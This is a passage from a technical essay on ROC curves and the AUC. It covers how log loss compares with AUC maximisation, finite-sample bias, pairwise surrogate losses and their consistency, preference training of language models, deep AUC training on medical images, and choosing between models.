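Liu and Zhu also tested the methods on a public data set of 4,521 records, with 17 features, from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. The constrained method again gave the best curve among the linear procedures, but it was no better than the weighted kernel SVM. They report curves without error bars, so it is unclear how much of the difference on this one data set is due to chance. In both the simulation and the bank data, using a richer class helped at least as much as correctly tracing the frontier of a poor class. They recommend the constrained method when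 a model must be simple, for example so that people can interpret it.

In *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve* (2005), Pepe, Cai and colleagues compared minimising log loss with maximising the AUC, using measurements of 957 protein markers in blood samples from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For pairs of markers, they fitted one weighted sum by maximising the logistic likelihood (the same as minimising log loss) and another by maximising the AUC. The table gives the AUCs for five of the eight pairs they report.

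| Markers | Better single marker | Logistic combination | AUC-maximising combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| v426 and v427 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| v652 and v877 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| v653 and v831 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| v354 and v365 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| v509 and v637 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

For the last two pairs, combining the markers by logistic regression does worse than using one marker alone. This cannot happen if the combination is chosen to maximise the AUC, because the model class includes each marker on its own.

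Pepe and colleagues chose these pairs because the difference was large, and for most pairs the two criteria gave similar curves. The 957 markers form 457,446 pairs, and with only 248 men, some pairs would show a large difference by chance. The table is good evidence that the gap can be wide in real measurements, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

To set sampling error aside, they treated the 248 men as the whole population. They drew 1,000 samples of the original size from this population, refitted both combinations for four of the pairs, and evaluated them on the whole population. For v426 and v427, the AUC-maximising combination had an average AUC of 0.754, almost equal to its limit of 0.756. The logistic combination averaged 0.636, so more data would not have closed the gap.

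When the logistic model is correct, the two criteria lead to the same weights. In 500 samples simulated from such a model, each with 50 cases and 50 controls, both methods had an average AUC of 0.838, compared with a best possible value of 0.842.

Logistic regression often finds good weights even when it assumes the wrong S-shaped curve. Pepe and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan that it does so under certain conditions on the features, provided that the true risk depends on a single weighted sum of them. Simulations by Pepe and colleagues agreed with this result. Using the AUC doesn't require specifying the curve's shape, as long as the risk rises with the weighted sum. The three-group example violates that assumption because the true risk neither consistently rises nor consistently falls as x increases.

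## When the model is estimated from finite data

Even when a model class contains η, a model fitted to a finite sample can rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose η is 0.5 for half of a population and 0.6 for the other half, and a model estimates each group's probability as the share of positives among 50 cases sampled from that group. The model class contains η because it allows any probability for each group.

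The difference between the two estimated shares is 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/50 + 0.24/50), or about 0.10. The shares come out in the wrong order in about 13% of samples and are equal in about 5%. If a tie counts as half a reversal, the model misorders the groups about 16% of the time. Each reversal lowers the AUC from 0.55 to 0.45, which is a regret of 0.10 by the formula for AUC regret. The expected regret is therefore about 0.016.

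With 1,000 cases from each group, the chance of a wrong order drops to about three in a million, and the expected regret is nearly zero. The probabilities improve more slowly. Their mean squared distance from η falls about twentyfold, from 0.0049 with 50 cases per group to 0.00025 with 1,000. Once the order is right, more data brings the model closer to η without raising its ROC curve.

With very little data, the model with the higher ROC curve can be further from η. For example, with 25 cases per group, the two-group model has a higher expected AUC than a model that ignores the groups and gives everyone the overall share of positives (0.53 against 0.50). But its mean squared distance from η is also higher (0.0098 against 0.0074).

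### When a wrong model ranks better than the right one

A wrong model can also have a better AUC than the right one. Suppose four groups of equal size have η = 0.39, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.61. The right model estimates a separate frequency for each group. A simpler model merges the two low groups and the two high groups, so it estimates only two frequencies. It is wrong because it gives the same probability to people with η = 0.39 and η = 0.41. The table shows approximate expected AUC regrets.

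| Cases per group | Four frequencies (right model) | Two frequencies (wrong model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Merging doubles the number of cases behind each estimate. With 10 cases per group, the right model misorders a low group and a high group about 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for the wrong model. The wrong model also always ties groups that are 0.02 apart, but this lowers the ROC curve much less than misordering groups that are 0.2 apart. With 1,000 cases per group, neither model confuses low with high, and only the wrong model's ties still lower its curve.

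### Error in the model and error in the measured curve

A fitted model's population ROC curve may be lower than the optimal curve because of error in the model. The model's ROC curve on a sample also differs from its population curve, in either direction, even when the score is η itself.

Hajek and Kang put a limit on the measurement error when the scores are the true likelihood ratios. They call two curves less than δ apart, roughly, if shifting one of them up and to the left by δ puts it above the other everywhere, and shifting it down and to the right by δ puts it below. With n₀ negative and n₁ positive cases, the chance that the measured curve is δ or more from the true one is at most

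2exp(−2n₀δ²) + 2exp(−2n₁δ²).

With 1,000 cases in each class, the chance of an error of 0.05 or more is at most 2.7%. With 100 positives, the bound guarantees only that the error is below 0.14 in 95% of samples, even with unlimited negatives.

If the true likelihood ratios are known, they can give a better estimate of the ROC curve. Hajek and Kang derive the maximum likelihood estimate, which doesn't use the labels. It counts each case as partly positive and partly negative, in proportions that depend on its likelihood ratio. Sadatsafavi and colleagues do something similar with predicted risks. In Hajek and Kang's simulations, the maximum likelihood estimate was considerably more accurate than the usual curve, especially when one class had few cases. But with likelihood ratios from a fitted model, the method would draw the curve that the model implies, which may be far from the actual one.

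### Measuring a model on its own training data

Byrne proves that the AUC measured on fresh, independent cases equals the population AUC on average, apart from a correction for samples in which every label is the same. When measured on the cases used to fit the model, the AUC is usually too high.

Suppose two groups both have η = 0.5, so group membership does not help predict the label. A model fitted to 50 cases from each group ranks the group that happened to have more positives first. Its AUC on those 100 cases is therefore never below 0.5 and averages about 0.54, although its AUC on new cases is 0.5. With ten such groups of ten cases each, the average AUC on the training data is about 0.66.

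This optimism remains when the groups really differ. When η is 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the AUC on the 100 training cases averages about 0.56. The model's actual AUC averages 0.535, and the AUC of η is 0.55. A curve measured on training data can thus lie above the optimal curve.

Holding back some of the data for evaluation solves the problem, but Hsu and Lieli point out that it reduces the statistical power of comparisons between models and that the result can depend on how the data are split. They therefore work out how much a curve measured on the training data varies from sample to sample.

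### Why small errors barely lower the AUC of a correct model

The population AUC is a function of the model's parameters. If the model is correct, the true parameters maximize this function, so its slope there is zero. A small error in the parameters therefore lowers the AUC by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Parameter errors typically shrink like 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so the loss in AUC shrinks like 1/n, while the random variation of a measured AUC shrinks only like 1/√n. Hsu and Lieli conclude that in a large sample, estimating the parameters makes no difference to the uncertainty of the AUC.

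This changes if the model is wrong. Log loss then generally leads to parameters that do not maximise the AUC, so the slope of the AUC is not zero there, and parameter errors affect the AUC as much as the ordinary variation does. Feng and colleagues show that choosing parameters to maximise the AUC avoids this even in a wrong model, because the slope is zero at the maximum. When the model is correct, log loss leads to the same ranking as maximising the AUC, and the slope is zero for both. Their claim that parameter uncertainty matters whenever the fitting criterion is not the AUC is therefore too broad.

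The true positive rate at a fixed threshold lacks this protection, even when the model is correct. Hsu and Lieli simulated 10,000 samples of 500 cases with three normally distributed features and a correct logistic model. From each sample they computed 90% confidence intervals for the true positive rate. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value.

| Threshold | True positive rate | Using η | Using fitted model, ignoring estimation | Using fitted model, corrected |
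|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 90% | 53% | 86% |

More data barely helped the uncorrected intervals. At a threshold of 0.8, they contained the true value 53% of the time with 200 cases and about 55% in the largest samples. At a threshold of 0.5, the intervals for the true positive rate minus the false positive rate worked without correction. Half of the simulated cases were positive, so the difference at this threshold is proportional to the quantity that the true parameters maximise in the proof from costs. The correction also usually helped in another simulation, where the logistic model was slightly wrong, but at a threshold of 0.33 it raised coverage only from 63% to 66%.

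These errors mostly move a point along the curve. For example, if the fitted intercept is a little too high, more people score above any given threshold, so both rates rise. Hsu and Lieli's formulas imply that, for a correct model, small parameter errors change the two rates in the proportion given by the slope of the curve. Such errors therefore barely change the height of the curve at a fixed false positive rate, just as they barely change the AUC. But someone who uses a threshold of 0.8 may still get quite different rates from those estimated in the sample.

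Feng and colleagues report a simulation that seems to show a large effect of estimation on the AUC. They generated 20,000 cases from a logistic model with coefficients 1 and −0.5, fitted the model on half of them and measured its AUC, about 0.77, on the rest. Using the true coefficients and the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, they estimated the standard deviation of the AUC as 0.0063. When they instead redrew the whole data set, split it at random and refitted the model each time, the standard deviation was 0.0151. They conclude that more than half of this larger standard deviation comes from parameter estimation and random splitting.

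The simulation does not separate these two sources, but neither looks large enough. The fitted coefficients had standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.030, and errors of that size change the population AUC by well under 0.001. Random splitting should not add much either, because each AUC comes from about 10,000 cases. The result is therefore weak evidence against Hsu and Lieli's argument, which applies directly to a correct logistic model like this one.

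### Why the standard test fails for nested models

Researchers often ask whether adding a new marker to a model raises its AUC. The usual test, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, compares two AUCs measured on the same cases. It treats both sets of scores as fixed, estimates the standard deviation of the difference in AUC, and assumes the difference is normally distributed.

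Suppose that one logistic model uses age and blood pressure, and a second adds a blood marker that doesn't help predict the outcome. The models are nested because setting the marker's coefficient to zero in the second gives the first. With unlimited data the fitted coefficient would be zero, so the two models would give identical scores and have equal AUCs in every sample. With finite data the fitted coefficient is slightly different from zero. If the smaller model is correct, the AUC has zero slope at the true parameters, so the difference between the AUCs shrinks like 1/n.

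The normal approximation describes variation that shrinks like 1/√n, and here that variation cancels. The remaining variation depends on the squares of the estimation errors and need not be normal. The cancellation happens exactly when the marker is useless, which is the hypothesis the test is supposed to check. Hsu and Lieli credit Demler and colleagues (2012) with pointing out that the DeLong test can mislead for nested models with estimated coefficients. Hsu and Lieli's own general method doesn't cover this case either, and they were still developing a test for it.

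Lieli and Hsu (2019) found a related problem in testing whether a fitted model is better than chance. In the example with two worthless groups, the model's AUC on its training data is never below 0.5, so it can't be normally distributed around 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the fitted score as fixed would give a false positive in about 10% of samples. With ten worthless groups of ten cases each, it would do so in most samples.

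The normal approximation can work well for models that are not nested. Feng and colleagues compared a logistic model that used only the first of their two features with one that used only the second. The AUCs were 0.73 and 0.62. The standard deviation of their difference was 0.0102 by the bootstrap and 0.0103 by the normal formula.

### Logistic models with many predictors

The flatness argument assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. If a study adds predictors as fast as it adds patients, the AUC lost by estimating each parameter shrinks, but the number of parameters grows. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, study this situation for unpenalized logistic regression. Their main results assume a correct model, normally distributed predictors and a fixed ratio κ of predictors to patients. Earlier work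 had shown that the fitted coefficients are systematically too large in this setting, so the predicted probabilities are overconfident no matter how many patients there are.

The AUC measured on the training data is also too high. If no predictor is related to the outcome and κ is small, this AUC exceeds 0.5 by about √(κ/π). With 50 such predictors and 1,000 patients, κ is 0.05 and the AUC is about 0.63, the same as with 500 predictors and 10,000 patients.

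Medical statisticians often correct for this with a bootstrap method due to Frank Harrell. They resample the patients with replacement, refit the model to the new sample, and measure the refitted model's AUC on both the new sample and the original one. They average the difference over many repetitions to estimate the optimism, then subtract that estimate from the original model's AUC.

Park and Lee prove that this correction can remain biased even with unlimited patients and repetitions. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original patients, so the refitted model has more predictors per distinct patient than the original. The original sample is also a poor substitute for new patients, because about 63% of its patients were used to refit the model. When the predictors are worthless and κ is small, about 29% of the optimism remains after the correction. In the example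 with 50 predictors, the corrected AUC is about 0.54, although the model does no better than chance.

The bias also occurred with useful predictors. Park and Lee calculated it for 48 settings of prevalence, signal strength and κ. In 10 of them, some combination of the predictors separates the resampled positives from the negatives perfectly, so the refitted model has no finite coefficients. In the other 38, the corrected AUC was always too high, by up to 0.101. The corrected Brier score was too high in some and too low in others, but always by less than 5% of its true value. In these 38 settings, the correction worked better for the Brier score, which measures closeness to η, than for the AUC.

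One common kind of bootstrap confidence interval performs even worse. As the sample grows, it narrows around a value that can be wrong, and its chance of containing the model's actual AUC can fall to zero.

Park and Lee's alternative needs only the original fit. Fitting pulls each patient's predicted log-odds towards that patient's own label, so they push it back by

λ × (predicted probability − label),

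where they calculate a single number λ from the fitted probabilities and κ. If λ is 0.5, a positive patient with a predicted risk of 70% gets an adjusted risk of 67%, and a negative patient with the same prediction gets 77%. They then compute the AUC, Brier score and log loss from the adjusted values. All three approach the original model's true performance as the sample grows, even where bootstrap refits fail. The adjusted values serve only to evaluate the model, and doctors would still use the original predictions.

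The method depends on the distribution of the predictors. Park and Lee extend it to some models with binary or skewed predictors, but they describe other distributions for which the adjusted Brier score and log loss remain biased. When the predictors are more general and the model may be wrong, they use a penalised regression and give confidence intervals only for log loss.

### When the true probabilities do not give the best expected AUC

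Finite data can also leave a forecaster unsure which model is right, and this uncertainty can cause the problem that Byrne found with dependent labels. His simplest counterexample has four cases, A to D. With probability 1/2 only A and B are positive, with probability 7/16 only C is, and with probability 1/16 only D is. The table compares the ranking by each case's probability of being positive (A and B tied, then C, then D) with one that moves C to the top.

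| Outcome | Chance | AUC with A and B first | AUC with C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B positive | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only C positive | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only D positive | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

C is less likely than A to be positive, but ranking C first gives the higher expected AUC because the AUC divides by the number of pairs with one positive and one negative case. If A and B are positive, there are four such pairs, so each counts for a quarter. If only C is positive, there are three, so each counts for a third.

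Uncertainty about the model can have the same effect. In another of Byrne's examples, a forecaster must rank 100 cases, 10 of which have a feature, and considers two models equally likely. Under the first, a case with the feature has a 40% chance of being positive and a case without it has a 50% chance. Under the second, the chances are 95% and 90%. Averaging the models gives 67.5% with the feature and 70% without it. Ranking by these averages puts the cases without the feature first and has an expected AUC of 0.496, while the opposite ranking has 0.504.

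The labels are independent under each model but dependent for a forecaster who doesn't know which model holds, because each positive label is evidence for the second model. The formula for AUC regret divides by π(1 − π), which is much smaller under the second model, where about 90% of cases are positive. A difference of 5 percentage points under the second model therefore changes the AUC more than a difference of 10 points under the first. The Brier score has no such divisor, and the averaged probabilities are still the best forecasts for it.

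Byrne proves that ranking by the true probabilities maximises the expected AUC even for dependent labels if the forecaster knows the number of positives in advance. A Kaggle competition on predicting links in a social network met this condition, because the organisers told competitors that exactly half of the 8,960 outcomes were positive. The result also holds when the forecaster is unsure of the model, provided that the labels are independent under every candidate model and all the candidates rank the cases in the same order. Counting the correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the number of positive-negative pairs avoids the problem. Byrne notes that both counterexamples involve quite extreme dependence between the labels, and the gain in the second is still only 0.008.

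## Training a model to maximise the area under the curve

Choosing the weights of two blood markers to maximise the AUC is easy, because only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking and a computer can try thousands of ratios. A neural network has millions of weights, too many to try every combination. Training has to change the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, and the AUC can't be used to choose the direction of those steps.

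### A loss over pairs

The loss for a pair of one positive and one negative case depends on d, the positive case's score minus the negative case's. It is 1 if d is below zero, 1/2 if d is zero and 0 if d is above zero. The average loss over all such pairs in a sample is 1 − AUC. A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the loss stays the same and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, add that maximising the AUC exactly often leads to NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

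The usual solution is a surrogate loss φ(d), which has a useful slope. Five are common.

| Surrogate | φ(d) |
|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−d)) |
| Exponential | e^(−d) |
| Square | (1 − d)² |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² |

All five losses are convex, so when the score is a weighted sum of the features, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) describes an online marketplace that used the logistic version and took the AUC as its main measure of model quality.

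### The pairwise logistic loss targets the true probabilities

Take two independent cases with true probabilities η and η′ and scores s and s′. The chance that the first is positive and the second negative is η(1 − η′), and the chance of the reverse is η′(1 − η). Pairs with equal labels cost nothing, so the expected logistic loss is

η(1 − η′) ln(1 + e^(−(s − s′))) + η′(1 − η) ln(1 + e^(s − s′)).

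Setting the derivative with respect to s − s′ to zero gives

e^(s − s′) = η(1 − η′) / (η′(1 − η)).

Taking logarithms gives s − s′ = logit η − logit η′, where logit η = ln(η/(1 − η)) is the log-odds. For the cases with η = 0.3 and η = 0.2, the best value of s − s′ is ln(0.24/0.14), or about 0.54.

A single score can meet this condition for every pair at once, namely

s(x) = logit η(x) + k

for any constant k. Only these scores minimise the loss. The AUC cannot tell x from x² in the population where η = x, but the pairwise logistic loss can, because neither of them is the log-odds of x plus a constant.

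The loss does not depend on k, because k cancels when we subtract one score from another, but we can find k from the prevalence π. The average of 1/(1 + e^(k − s)) over the population must equal π, and this average falls as k rises, so only one value of k fits. Someone who knows the prevalence can therefore recover η completely by minimising the pairwise logistic loss over a rich enough class.

Ordinary log loss, applied to one case at a time, gives the same score with k = 0. With unlimited data and a model class that contains logit η, the two losses produce the same model except for the constant k.

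Minimising the exponential loss gives a score equal to half the log-odds plus a constant. The learning algorithm AdaBoost minimises this loss over single cases, and RankBoost minimises it over pairs. Gao and Zhou prove that the two algorithms are equivalent with unlimited data.

The score that minimises the square loss is a linear function of the probability that a case would be positive if positives and negatives were equally common. That probability rises with η, so the score ranks cases correctly. The score can be converted into η using the prevalence and some data to estimate the slope and intercept.

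### Why the hinge loss can give the wrong order

A surrogate is consistent for the AUC if, for every population, any sequence of scores whose expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an AUC that approaches its maximum. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex φ is consistent if it is differentiable, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions. They also prove that the hinge loss, which has a corner at d = 1, is inconsistent.

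Here is an example that satisfies the conditions of their proof. The three groups are equally large.

| Group | η | Best score for hinge loss | Best score for logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |

Minimising the hinge loss gives the low and middle groups the same score, which lowers the AUC from 0.634 to 0.612. Moving the low group's score down to −1 would put all three groups in the right order. This would reduce the expected loss for a random low case paired with a random middle case from 0.50 to 0.40. But it would increase the expected loss for a random low case paired with a random high case from 0.24 to 0.36, because the low case is the only positive one in 12% of those pairs, and their loss would rise from 2 to 3.

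For any two groups taken alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the group with the higher η scores exactly 1 more, which is the right order. But the same score has to work for every pair, and three groups cannot all be 1 apart. The logistic loss avoids this problem because the best score difference for each pair is the difference in log-odds, so the log-odds themselves are the best score for every pair.

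If the features determine the label, so that η is always 0 or 1, the hinge loss is consistent. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) builds simple points-based scores using a related measure, Norton and Uryasev's buffered AUC, which is the tightest concave lower bound on the AUC. If the scores can be rescaled freely, maximising buffered AUC is equivalent to minimising the pairwise hinge loss, so it can produce the same kind of tie.

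### Consistent surrogates can still fail in a restricted class

Consistency assumes that the class contains every function of the features. In the earlier example where logistic regression on one feature ranked people worse than chance, a pairwise surrogate would do no better. Suppose the score is bx. At b = 0, the slope of the expected loss as b increases is

φ′(0) × (average x among positives − average x among negatives).

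The loss falls as b rises from zero, because the positives had the higher average and φ′(0) is negative for all five surrogates. The loss is also convex, so its minimum is at a positive b. Minimising any of the five surrogates therefore gives the worse order, although maximising the AUC itself would give the better one.

A non-convex surrogate can follow the step more closely. *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* (2026) lists the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(sd)), where s is a positive scaling constant, among AUC-consistent losses. The sigmoid levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs. In the same example, its lowest loss is at a negative b, as it should be, but it also has a shallow local minimum at a positive b, and training that starts from b = 0 reaches that minimum first.

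Convex surrogates thus give up much of the advantage that maximising the AUC has when the class does not contain the truth.

### Finding the weights without knowing the curve

The best argument for maximising the AUC comes from econometrics. In a single-index model, the true probability depends on the features only through one weighted sum:

η(x) = Λ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where Λ, called the link function, is increasing. Logistic regression assumes that Λ is the logistic curve. In 1987 Aaron Han proposed a way to estimate the weights without assuming any particular Λ. His maximum rank correlation estimator chooses the weights for which the case with the higher weighted sum most often also has the higher label. Feng and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels, this is the same as maximising the AUC on the sample.

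The estimator works because the true weights put every pair in the order of η, which gives the highest possible AUC. If the features vary enough, weights in any other proportion put some pairs in the wrong order. The ranking determines only the proportions of the weights, so the first weight is usually set to 1. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that the error shrinks like 1/√n.

Isotonic regression of the labels on the weighted sum can then estimate Λ. So in a single-index model, maximising the AUC and then recalibrating leads to η even if the shape of Λ is unknown.

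Replacing the step function with a surrogate loses this protection. The pairwise logistic loss is minimised by a score equal to the log-odds plus a constant, and a weighted sum can equal that score only if Λ is a logistic curve. With another link function, minimising the loss may give weights in the wrong proportions.

### Preference training of language models

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies maximum rank correlation to language models. Developers often have a model write two responses to a prompt, ask a person or another AI system to pick the better one, and train the model on these preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, assumes that each response has a reward, an unobserved number for how good it is, and that the chance of picking the first response is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the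 choices follow a different curve, DPO can infer the wrong rewards.

Kallus allows any increasing curve. The aim of training is the highest average reward within a fixed distance of a starting model, called the reference model. With the standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best model has a simple form. For each response,

ln(new probability / reference probability) = reward/β + a term that depends only on the prompt,

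where β is a positive constant. Subtracting this expression for one response from the same expression for the other removes the prompt term. The difference, t, is proportional to the difference in rewards, so the chance that the first response wins is an increasing function of t. This is a single-index model with t in place of the weighted sum.

A case is now a comparison between two responses, and it is positive if the first response won. The AUC of t is the probability that t is higher for a random comparison the first response won than for a random comparison it lost. Maximising this AUC over possible language models recovers t up to a positive factor, which is set by how far the model is allowed to be from the reference model.

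An increasing transformation of t would have the same AUC, but most are impossible here. If response A beats B by u and B beats C by v, then A must beat C by u + v. Squaring the differences, or transforming them in any other nonlinear way, breaks this rule, so only rescaling remains, provided there are at least three responses and enough variety among them.

With this restriction, a high AUC does imply closeness. Kallus proves that, under certain conditions, including that the class contains the best model, the AUC regret is at least a constant times the squared distance between the learned t and the true one, after the best rescaling. The curve that turns t into a probability remains unknown, but preference training doesn't need it.

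The guarantees for learning t from data are weak. For one fairly complex class of models, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/12) when maximising the AUC and like n^(−1/4) with another of Kallus's methods, which estimates the unknown curve during training. Halving the guaranteed error takes about 4,000 times as much data with the first method and 16 times with the second. These are upper limits on the error, so the real gap between the methods may be smaller.

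To train real networks, Kallus replaces the step with the logistic loss. Let sᵢ be the value of t in comparison i when the preferred response comes first. DPO averages ln(1 + e^(−sᵢ)) over the comparisons, while the new method averages ln(1 + e^(−sᵢ − sⱼ)) over pairs of comparisons. The sum appears because swapping the two responses in comparison j turns it into a negative case with value −sⱼ.

In a simulation, Kallus generated 1,000 preferences over ten actions, trained a small neural network on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The true curve was the average of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by an amount that varied from 0 to 1.5. With no shift, all the methods did well. DPO got worse as the shift grew. The ranking method did too, but it got worse by less than DPO when the shift was small. Kallus attributes the ranking method's decline to the logistic surrogate.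 The method that estimated the curve was best at every shift.

Another experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight language model, with two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Kallus scored the responses with a separate reward model and generated artificial preferences from the scores, using the same kinds of curve. DPO's performance again declined as the curve moved away from the logistic. This time the ranking method was the most stable of the alternatives, but the evidence is thin because there were only four repetitions, and the preferences were not human.

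### What ordinary log loss already provides

Training with ordinary log loss does not require pairs of examples. Agarwal's bounds show that a model with small excess log loss has small AUC regret, so minimising log loss over a class rich enough to approximate η also gives a nearly optimal ranking. Agarwal notes that AdaBoost and logistic regression often rank well in practice, although neither trains on pairs.

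When positives are rare, people often prefer to train on the AUC. Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, argue that the imbalance in medical images easily misleads the standard approach. But the target of log loss is still η at every x, even if only one case in a thousand is positive. Giving positives more weight adds the same constant to the target log-odds of every case, so their order doesn't change. Imbalance can still cause trouble when the model class is restricted, data are scarce or training is incomplete.

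If the model is correct, maximum likelihood can also use the data more efficiently, and Feng and colleagues warn that the maximum AUC estimator may be less precise. The disadvantage can be very small, as in the simulation by Pepe and colleagues, where the two methods ranked cases equally well.

Log loss pushes a model towards calibration as well as good ranking, while a model trained to maximise the exact AUC needs recalibrating before its scores can serve as probabilities.

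### Deep networks trained on pairs

The number of pairs is an obstacle for large data sets. CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images. If a tenth of them show a particular disease, there are about 4.5 billion positive–negative pairs. The square loss avoids the problem, because its average over all pairs equals

variance of the positives' scores + variance of the negatives' scores + (1 − gap)²,

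where the gap is the average score of the positives minus that of the negatives. A computer can calculate these quantities without forming any pairs. Ying and colleagues used this in 2016 to design a training algorithm that handles one case at a time.

But the square loss also penalises pairs that are already in the right order. If a positive case outscores a negative one by 3, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, the same as if it had scored 1 lower than the negative. Yuan and colleagues show that such easy pairs can make a model worse, and that the loss is sensitive to wrong labels. Their AUC margin loss replaces the last term with max(0, m − gap)², so it stops pushing the averages apart when the gap reaches a chosen margin m.

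When the labels are uncertain, this change doesn't affect the optimal scores, given unlimited data and a rich class of scoring functions. The score that minimises the square loss with margin m has a gap below m, and the two losses are identical for such gaps. Any advantage of the margin loss must therefore come from how training behaves on finite data or with a limited network.

Yuan and colleagues ranked first of more than 150 entries in the CheXpert competition in August 2020, with a score more than 2% above Stanford's baseline. In a Kaggle melanoma contest, their combined models came 33rd out of 3,314 teams, but their best single model beat the winning team's by more than 2%. Competition results can't isolate the effect of the loss, because entries also differ in other ways. In their own comparisons on four kinds of medical images, the margin loss beat both log loss and the square loss.

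Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared more losses in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, training networks on eight image tasks and eight language tasks. They used log loss alone, each of the five pairwise surrogates from the start, or log loss first and a pairwise surrogate afterwards. The table gives AUCs on held-out data for six of the tasks. The first three used an image network, and the others used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

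| Task | Log loss | Hinge | Logistic | Squared hinge | Log loss, then squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple disease | 0.606 | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Severity of eye disease | 0.828 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.831 |
| Skin lesions | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Fear in online comments | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.970 |
| Contradiction between texts | 0.724 | 0.520 | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
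| Whether one text implies another | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.711 | 0.864 | 0.863 |

There are 12 results for these two networks. Training with squared hinge from the start beat log loss on six and lost on six, with an average gain of about 0.005. Starting with log loss and switching to squared hinge won on nine, with an average gain of about 0.009. That gain is similar to the typical standard deviation between training runs on one task, so the advantage is modest.

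The pairwise logistic loss did worse than ordinary log loss on 11 of the 12, by about 0.04 on average. The two have the same target, so the difference must come from training. Chen and colleagues attribute it to how strongly each surrogate loss pushes a pair towards the right order, which is given by −φ′(d).

| Surrogate | Positive scores 3 lower | Positive scores 1 lower | Positive scores 2 higher |
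|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 20 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| Square | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The hinge loss has the same size of gradient for slight and severe ordering errors, and the logistic loss almost does. A few extreme pairs, which may be mislabelled, can dominate the gradient of the exponential loss. The square loss pushes the scores of well-ordered pairs back together. Of these losses, only the squared hinge has a gradient that grows with the size of the error and is zero for well-ordered pairs.

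A network that starts with poor weights can also get stuck, because many pairs are severely misordered but their gradients nearly cancel. Random variation between small batches of training data normally helps a network escape, but with pairwise losses this variation can be unusually weak in the direction the network needs to move.

Training with log loss first helps because a low log loss leaves few severely misordered pairs. If a positive case scores at least M below a negative one, either the positive scores −M/2 or less, or the negative scores M/2 or more, and log loss penalises both. For example, if the average log loss is 0.3 in each class, at most 28% of pairs can be misordered by 4 or more. On the contradiction task, starting this way improved the result of training with the hinge loss from 0.520 to 0.704, but log loss alone reached 0.724.

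### Weighting an ensemble by its AUC

The same choice of objective arises when combining finished models. Super Learner averages the predictions of several models, using weights that add up to 1. It chooses the weights by cross-validation, using each model's predictions for cases it was not fitted on. Its standard R software can choose weights that minimise squared error, minimise log loss or maximise the AUC.

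In *Super Learner*, a tutorial for medical researchers, Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026) recommend squared error as a starting point, log loss when the user needs calibrated probabilities, and the AUC only when ranking is the sole aim. They advise checking the choice with a further round of cross-validation.

The example library includes a model that predicts the average outcome for everyone. Suppose the only other model predicts η exactly, and η is uniform between 0 and 1. Any positive weight on the second model then gives the ensemble the highest possible AUC, 5/6. With a weight of 10%, the ensemble's predictions would all lie between 45% and 55%. Their mean squared distance from η would be 0.0675, about four fifths of that for a model that predicts 50% for everyone. Minimising squared error or log loss would put all the weight on the second model.

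## Using ROC curves to choose between models, and between models and people

Choosing between two models is easy if one model's ROC curve is never below the other's. For any threshold on the model with the lower curve, the other model has a threshold with no more false positives and no fewer true positives, so its average loss is no higher, however the two kinds of error are weighted. If a clinic can treat only a fixed number of patients, the model with the higher curve also finds at least as many positives among them. The user still has to find the right threshold, which may require recalibration, as it did for x².

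### When the curves cross

If two curves cross, the better model depends on which thresholds people will use. Baranovski gives the example of a lender with ten applicants, five who will repay (label 1) and five who will default (label 0). Ordered from highest score to lowest, the applicants' labels are 1011101000 under model A and 1110001010 under model B. The table shows the Youden index for each number of loans, which here is the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved.

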